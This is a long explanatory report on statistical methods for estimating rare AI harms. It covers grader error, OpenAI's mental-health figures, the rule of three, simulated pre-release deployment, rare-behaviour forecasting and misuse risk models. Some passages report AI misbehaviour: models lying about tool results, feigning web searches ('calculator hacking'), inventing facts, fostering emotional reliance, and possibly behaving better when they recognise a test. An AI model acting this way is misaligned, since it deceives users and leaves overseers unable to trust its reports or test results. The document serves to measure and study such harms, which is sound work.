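| Method | 95% margin, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 2.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest form | ± 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, flags counted as 0.35 | ± 2.0 |
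| People check all 770 flagged conversations and 19,230 of the others | ± 0.8 |

The last method is the most precise because people check every flag. This removes all the false positives and leaves about 270 confirmed cases, so the only harm left to estimate is the roughly 30 cases in the million that the grader missed. The idea is the same as sampling high-risk conversations more often, with the grader's flag as the risk score. For the assistant, this is clearly the best use of 20,000 human labels.

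### A grader that flagged nothing

Correcting for grader error can't recover the true rate if the grader never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality check failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the error rates are, so the operator would have learned nothing about the true rate from this check.

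The language model inside the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the order confirmation step. But the scoring scheme had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 notes went under brand voice. The final verdict did not depend on any of the three scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

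These conversations came from a test program that favoured difficult situations, so the defect rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would encounter defects. The same failure could happen anywhere, but an operator can easily test for it by inserting conversations known to be harmful and checking whether they appear in the final count. The operator should also have people read a random sample of the conversations the grader passed, since harm the grader missed can only be found there.

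How much of the conversation the grader sees also affects which faults it catches. Zhang and colleagues found that the check did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as a reply in the wrong language. It did worst on faults that appear only when two messages are compared, as when "confirm my order" refers to an order three messages back. Similarly, a factual answer about medicines may look harmless by itself but be unsafe if the user showed signs of suicide risk ten messages earlier.

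### When experts disagree

Measuring sensitivity and false positive rate requires correct labels, but people sometimes miss defects they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. The two reviewers agreed on 72 (90%), but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one reviewer had overlooked a real defect. Adding reviewers can correct such oversights. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer in both policy areas tested.

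Experts can also judge the same reply differently, and adding reviewers will not settle the disagreement. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies to users in serious distress, the experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* adds that there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions self-harm.

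Two clinicians can agree on 75% of replies and still report very different rates of harm. Suppose a lenient clinician calls 50 of 1,000 replies unsafe, and a strict one calls the same 50 and another 250 unsafe. They agree on 750 replies, or 75%, but one reports a rate of 5% and the other 30%. A grader trained to match the lenient clinician would have poor sensitivity by the strict one's standard. The operator has to choose a standard and write it down before measuring. It could also publish the rate under both standards, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

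### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations, the source of those agreement figures, is one of the few cases in which a developer has published rates from live use. It contains several kinds of figure that are easy to confuse. These are the ones for suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users' state |
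| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent | 0.05% | Users' state |
| Replies in live use that fell short of the desired behaviour | 65% fewer after the update | Model's replies, relative change only |
| Difficult test conversations, graded automatically | 91% compliant, up from 77% | Model's replies to chosen hard cases |
| Difficult test conversations, rated by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Model's replies to chosen hard cases |

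OpenAI estimated that the update cut non-compliant replies by 65% to 80% across all the mental-health topics. The 80% reduction was for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The harm rate is the rate of risky messages multiplied by the rate of bad replies to them, as in Yu and colleagues' corrected figures. OpenAI published the rate of risky messages but not the rate of bad replies. If 2% of replies to the 0.05% of messages that are risky were bad, there would be 1 bad reply in every 100,000 messages, or 1 in 10,000 if 20% were bad. A 65% reduction is compatible with either. Because the rate of bad replies was missing, Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on results from difficult tests.

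The 0.15% figure would also make a poor threshold. Most of these people would presumably have been at risk without ChatGPT. An operator could lower the figure by driving them away, and it would rise if more people in distress came to the service, even if the service helped them.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no false positive rate or uncertainty intervals, so readers can't correct the figures themselves. If the system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, a third of the reported 0.15% would be false positives. The automatic test scores are uncertain in the same way because OpenAI used language models to grade the replies.

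Many of the figures published since then describe tests rather than live use. For GPT-5.1, the next version of the model, OpenAI reported early measurements from live use alongside tests close to a worst case, and explained that only the live measurements show how common a risk is in deployment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, announced tests with long simulated conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a voice model scored 0.98 on synthetic self-harm prompts, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode, but cautioned that the scores are not a guide to safety across all live traffic. In October 2026, the company released its first report on how teenagers use its products, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

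OpenAI said in its original post that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, but news outlets have kept using the 0.15% figure. Platformer multiplied it by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* multiplied it by 900 million to get 1.35 million. The second estimate is higher only because it uses a larger number of users, and it assumes that the rate stayed the same for ten months while OpenAI changed its models and gained 100 million users.

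## Estimating rare harms and harms of a model not yet released

The invented assistant's reviewers found about 270 misstatements of investment fees and risks in 20,000 conversations because they knew where to look. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the reviewers don't know where to look, they would probably find no cases in a random sample of 20,000. If they find none, the operator can calculate how high the rate could be but can't estimate the rate itself.

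### What zero events prove

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harm events in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An operator therefore needs about 300,000 conversations without a harm event to show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. The multiplier of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The multiplier is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives medical researchers a general formula for this calculation.

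Drug-safety specialists call the 95% version the rule of three and use it for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers it to rates based on voluntary reports, but it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. After a 300-patient trial, for example, the bound is 1 in 100 even if the true rate is 1 in a million. A bound above the limit may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

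The bound also requires that the conversations be a random sample of the traffic that the limit covers, that the harm rate stay the same afterwards, and that the conversations be independent. If 300,000 conversations come from 30,000 users, and harm depends entirely on who the user is, the sample is only as informative as 30,000 independent conversations.

The rule of three also assumes that the grader catches every harm event. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the bound after n clean conversations rises to 3 ÷ (s × n), so a grader that catches half needs 600,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000 for the same bound. A quality check passed all 100 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations despite 23 defects, and applying the rule of three to that result would have put the defect rate below 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection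 was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

Reading 300,000 conversations at one minute each would take people 5,000 hours, so a model has to do most of the grading. If its false positive rate is 5 per 10,000, it will flag about 150 harmless conversations, and people have to check each one before the operator can report zero harmful conversations.

Sampling high-risk conversations more often doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example, reviewers read 10,000 of the 9.9 million conversations with low risk scores. If they find no harm there, the bound is 3 per 10,000, so there could still be almost 3,000 harm events a month.

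The operator can reduce the number of conversations it reviews much further if the harm is possible only in a kind of conversation that it can identify. For example, the assistant's limit of 100 unsafe conversations a month is 2% of the 5,000 that involve users at risk of suicide, so a sample of 150 from this group with no unsafe replies is enough to show that the rate is below the limit. But the operator has to find nearly all of the 5,000. If it misses 500 because the signs are subtle, and the assistant misses the same signs, more than 100 of those 500 could be unsafe.

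### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A model that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed for this case and published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
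2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions and count how often each listed behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real replies and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments, among others. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concern content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concern conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

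For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, they compared simulated and real rates in hindsight.

Simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases where a content behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, and simulation got all four right. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how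 often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its summary but omits the restriction to large changes.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4.

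| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

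Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it were searching. It was forecast to become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

Overall, simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but an operator doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

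After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two data errors that had both favoured simulation. Simulation still beat challenging prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer treat this result as confirmatory.

An operator could allow for such errors by requiring the forecast to be well below the limit. Multiplying every GPT-5.4 forecast by four would have covered the actual rate for 19 of the 20 behaviours, but calculator hacking would have needed a factor of 21. These factors come from one release, so the next model could need larger ones. The rates are per reply, so an operator with a limit per conversation has to convert them.

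### Behaviour that nobody has listed

The third step of the method searches for new kinds of misbehaviour. In hindsight, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in these deployments, so the search has only one success, on a fairly common behaviour.

After GPT-5.4's release, the same kind of search through about 700,000 real conversations found no new types of misalignment. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000 conversations, but the researchers claim only that no new type occurs more often than 2.9 per 100,000. Their bound is higher because they assume the search needs at least ten examples to detect a pattern, and allow for up to ten unknown types. If a type occurred at 2.9 per 100,000, a sample of this size would contain about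 20 examples of it on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time.

OpenAI says the method works for known behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains only one example on average.

### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start to ask for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations from its own deployment:

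actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ forecast)

The first factor measures how unrealistic the simulation is, because the conversations come from the right period. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. The two can partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the true rate even when both errors are present.

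The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from the live service, and they have since fixed the difference. This explanation is plausible, but they have not yet published new forecasts to confirm it.

The age of the conversations mattered less, although a behaviour's rate often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. The researchers think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

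Tools are harder to simulate because later steps depend on earlier actions, such as deleting a file. Using real tools would risk letting an untested model delete real files, so the researchers had another language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, asking a GPT-5.4 model to pick the real session over the simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access.

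### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower harm rate in testing than in use. If it recognised 99% of test prompts and never misbehaved on those, the measured rate would be a hundredth of the true one. Even 3 million test conversations without harm would prove little, because they would not be a sample of its behaviour with users.

Williams and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

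| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copy mostly recognised conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

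Simulated conversations are much closer to real use on all three measures. The copy had to separate tests from real use, so its results don't rule out that a model could tell simulated conversations from real ones. The other two measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

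### Three measures of a rare behaviour

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe reply many times and then a harmful one. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three measures from it:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
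- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of the n queries once.

They can rank models differently. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 queries. Model A gives a harmful reply to one query 60% of the time and never to the others. Model B has a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to each query.

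| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 60% | 0.02% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 60% | 86% |
| Average number of harmful replies | 0.6 | 2 |

Only the last row can be used in the expected-harm formula, after dividing it by the 10,000 queries to get a harm rate. Model B has the higher rate, even though no single query looks dangerous. Aggregate risk is useful for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable. It is less useful for common harms because it is always close to 100%. For example, an assistant with 10 million conversations a month and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 is practically certain to cause some harm.

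### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a small test, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the query's rank. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probabilities for a much larger number of queries.

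Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −4 to −3, three-quarters of its earlier size. If it shrinks by the same ratio each time the queries become ten times rarer, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.6%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 2%.

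In the main experiments, the researchers tested whether Claude models would reveal instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of using the ten with the highest risk.

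Each forecast rests on only ten queries, so a different test set could give a different line. The largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and the researchers assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones. Most results also concern the chance of one exact harmful text, which takes little computation to find but is lower than the chance of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a telling keyword. Their forecasts of whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50% were correct three-quarters of the time.

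### Sampling from a less safe version

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by asking repeatedly takes tens of thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number with *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more common, sample from this less safe version, and correct for the difference:

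estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model ÷ probability under the less safe version]

Suppose 50 of 500 replies sampled from the less safe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the real model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the real model would usually contain no harmful ones. The less safe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the real model could, because the correction can't account for replies that version never produces. The researchers ensure this by mixing the two versions.

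In tests on five small models with 313 harmful requests, the method generally matched ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. The researchers could check it only against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, so estimates far below 1 in 10,000 remain unconfirmed.

The results also show that a model that answers a request safely once may still answer it harmfully over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it generated 10,000 random replies to each. Rephrasing a request without changing its meaning could also raise the chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to a whole category of requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders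 rarely have for commercial models.

### Searching in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It begins with 1,000 prompts from a fixed random procedure and ranks the replies by severity. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe replies, varies them to produce 900 more whose replies meet the severity cutoff for the top 100, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.1.

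For Qwen3-14B, the program made three cuts, each keeping 10% of the group, and 41% of the final group passed the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000. It took 3,700 replies, and ordinary sampling would have found only one or two cases in the same number. In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average estimates agreed within the margin of error, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much lower probabilities.

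The behaviours in this study were extremely long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but don't directly injure anyone. Applying the method to other harms would require a severity score that rises gradually, because the program has to identify which harmless replies came closest to harm. The prompts are strings of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) that the procedure picks using a second model's vocabulary. Changing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates in real use.

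*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated much lower probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It used very small models and a simple event, the model outputting one particular token. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found no case and returned an estimate of zero, which is not evidence that the model is safe. Among the remaining methods, one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, and a less biased one mostly did better when both errors counted about equally. An operator checking a safety limit has good reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate could lead them to pass an unsafe system.

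### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Access needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use, rate around 1 in 100,000 | Random sample and the rule of three | Conversation logs | Harm the grader misses |
| Model in use, harm limited to an identifiable kind of conversation | Sample of those conversations | Logs and a reliable way to find them | Conversations the search misses |
| Model not yet released, rate above about 1 in 200,000 replies | Deployment simulation | Recent logs and the new model | New uses, and tools that behave differently |
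| Up to about 1,000 times more queries than the test | Extrapolation | Many replies per query, or the model's output probabilities | Changes in what users ask |
| Known dangerous request, chance around 1 in 10,000 | Importance sampling | Model weights | Other wordings, and how often users ask |
| Comparison of models from outside, chance around 1 in 10,000 | Search in steps | Prompts and replies | How often such prompts occur in real use |

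Outsiders can also replay public conversations instead of private logs, with some loss of accuracy.

An operator usually has to combine methods to estimate harm rates below 1 in a million. Suppose 1 in 50,000 of the assistant's conversations contains a particular dangerous request, and importance sampling over many realistic wordings puts the average chance of a harmful reply at 1 in 1,000. The harm rate is 1 in 50 million conversations, or about one case every five months. Random sampling alone would need 150 million conversations without a harmful reply, or 15 months of the assistant's entire traffic, to show that the rate was below that level. This estimate holds only if each user asks once, since a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

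## Modelling misuse harm that happens outside the system's records

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to polish a letter and then uses the letter to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. The operator's log shows an ordinary writing task. The victim has never used the assistant and loses her money weeks later, so even reading every log wouldn't reveal the harm. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights has no logs to read. To estimate this kind of harm, an operator has to model the steps from the system's use to the loss.

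### Attempts, success and harm

A *pathway* is one way in which people could use a system to hurt others, such as fraud against individuals. With N for the attempts in a year, P for the probability of success and H for the average harm per success, the misuse formula given earlier becomes a sum over pathways:

added harm = Σ (N₁P₁H₁ − N₀P₀H₀)

Here 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it. Suppose that without the assistant, fraudsters would make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2% of them and take 1,000 dollars each time, for a total of 200,000 dollars. With the assistant, they make 12,000 attempts and succeed in 2.5%, for a total of 300,000 dollars. The assistant adds 100,000 dollars of harm a year. Subtracting one large estimate from another magnifies relative errors. If the true total with the assistant were 250,000 dollars, a sixth lower, the added harm would be half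 as large.

An attempt often requires several steps. P is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Four steps at 50% each give a P of about 6%. If AI raises one of them to 60%, P rises only to 7.5%, but if it raises all four to 60%, P roughly doubles to 13%. Sometimes either of two routes is enough to pass a step. If the routes are independent and have chances a and b, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so an analyst who overlooks a route will underestimate P.

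### Where the inputs come from

Records of past incidents can supply the values without AI, but victims report only some of their losses. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, 30 times as much. The records also rarely show whether AI played a part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that as criminals start to use AI routinely, it will be harder to observe what they would achieve without it.

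Capability tests show whether a model can do something, but not how many people will use it to do harm or how much damage they will cause. The results can also be imprecise. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about how closely the simulation resembles a real, defended network.

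Analysts fill the remaining gaps with expert judgement. As evidence arrives, they can update those judgements with Bayesian methods, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends for combining experts' beliefs with limited data. For example, if experts put a success rate at 20%, an analyst might count that estimate as 10 trials with 2 successes. If 2 of 40 real trials then succeed, the updated estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40), or 8%.

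### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for building such a model:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small representative set.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each step, and the damage per success.
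3. Estimate these quantities without AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose *key risk indicators*, which are measurable signs of how much AI could help, such as scores on a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

In step 5, the experts see a test task and assume it is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. They estimate, for example, the chance that an attacker with access to that AI would complete a certain step of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts make their first estimates alone, discuss them as a group and revise them. They repeat this for about five difficulty levels for each quantity, and a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

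In step 6, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each run uses values from only one expert because someone who expects many attempts may also expect more of them to succeed.

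The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the variation between individual attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when a few enormous losses account for most of it, and they advise modelling those losses separately.

### A calculation for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used this structure, though not the full six steps, to ask how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from the estimate of $500 billion in damage a year without AI (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divided it among ten pathways. For each pathway, they then made assumptions about how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed.

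For example, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year to extort large companies. Half succeed, and each success causes 4 million dollars of harm, for a total of 100 billion dollars. AI adds 5,000 attempts (10%), and 60% of the added attempts succeed, the rate in the simulated network test. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × 4 million, or 12 billion dollars. Across all ten pathways, the added harm is 67.9 billion dollars a year if the developer offers the model to the public through its own servers.

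They then multiply the harm by a number for how widely the developer releases the model, with public access set to 1.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | 135.8 billion dollars |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 billion dollars |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 billion dollars |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 billion dollars |
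| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Under 0.01 billion dollars |

The multipliers in the third and fourth rows depend on the attacker. A skilled attacker is more likely than an amateur to get through vetting, for instance by posing as a legitimate business.

To keep the added harm under 1 billion dollars, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. The limit would be about 7% if the baseline were 100 billion dollars, and about 0.7% if it were 1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check safeguards against, and don't claim that any existing safeguards reach it. Vetting appears sufficient in the table only because of the multipliers they assumed for it.

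They acknowledge that little evidence supports the inputs. The multipliers and the division into pathways are their own illustrative assumptions, and they chose the pathway values to add up to 500 billion. The 1 billion dollar figure comes from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns damage from a single incident, whereas their total covers a year of mostly small crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common, less sophisticated attacks. Defenders' use of AI might prevent many of these attacks, but they set that benefit to zero in the calculation.

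Another assumption lowers the total. The 67.9 billion dollars includes only harm from extra attempts, as if attackers who were already active gained nothing from AI. But in six of the ten pathways, the assumed success rate is higher with AI than without it. If existing attempts in those pathways also succeeded at the higher rate, the added harm would be about 164 billion dollars.

### How errors multiply

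Suppose an operator multiplies three factors to estimate that misuse adds 100,000 dollars of harm a year, and each factor could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). The true figure could therefore be as low as about 3,700 dollars or as high as 2.7 million dollars, a 729-fold range.

If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all point the same way. Suppose each factor has a 90% chance of being between a third of and three times its best guess, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the product then runs from about 15,000 to 670,000 dollars, so the top is 45 times the bottom. If the errors always move together, the top is the full 729 times the bottom.

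Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI that helps with one step of an attack will often help with the others. Modelling these dependencies is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten.

Uncertainty also increases the expected harm, because the few cases with very high harm raise the average. With the independent errors above, the average is about 195,000 dollars, nearly twice the product of the best guesses. Anterola and colleagues multiply single values and leave the simulation step for later work, so their totals don't include this increase.

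They vary several assumptions, and the added harm under public access stays above $1 billion each time. Changing several at once gives a much wider range. They estimate the success rate against large companies at 60% using the simulated network and 8.4% by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. With the lower rate, a baseline of $100 billion, and defences that cancel all the harm from less sophisticated attacks, the total falls to about $0.55 billion. With a baseline of $1 trillion and the higher success rates applied to existing attempts too, it rises to about $330 billion. Neither combination is likely, but the two results differ by a factor of about 600.

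### Why there is no figure for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological misuse but gave no estimate of harm. For cybercrime, they can compare each factor with some data, however poor. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts could estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties, but there are no recorded outcomes to correct their estimates.

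Existing tests don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers an attempt from beginning to end, that independent groups have validated, and that current models have not already mastered. Trials in which people attempt parts of the work with and without AI come closest, but those they cite are small and report no confidence intervals. In one developer's series, the measured benefit rose from 1.82 to 1.97 times between two models, and the developer then judged the next model slightly less helpful, but these differences could be noise.

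They therefore describe the evidence that a future threshold would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps attackers at the stages that now hold them back. This is better than a casualty figure, which readers would have remembered without recalling that nobody could check it.

### Visible assumptions and false precision

The main argument for these models is that they make assumptions explicit. Someone who thinks AI will add 5% more attempts against large companies, not 10%, can change that number and see the estimate fall from $12 billion to $6 billion, which they couldn't do with a claim that AI gives attackers "significant" help. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses measured the same way over time don't rise, the analysts have reason to revise it.

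Breaking a misuse scenario into more steps makes each step easier to estimate and may show where a safeguard would help most. But the total can look precise even when it rests on guesses. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the extra detail was justified when the data are so poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy.

The reliability of these estimates depends heavily on whether the experts are *calibrated*, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario. The experts' confidence varied widely. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as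 the hypothetical AI became more capable. Errors in quantities can distort the product most because quantities have no upper limit. The study could measure disagreement but not calibration, because nobody knows the true values. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

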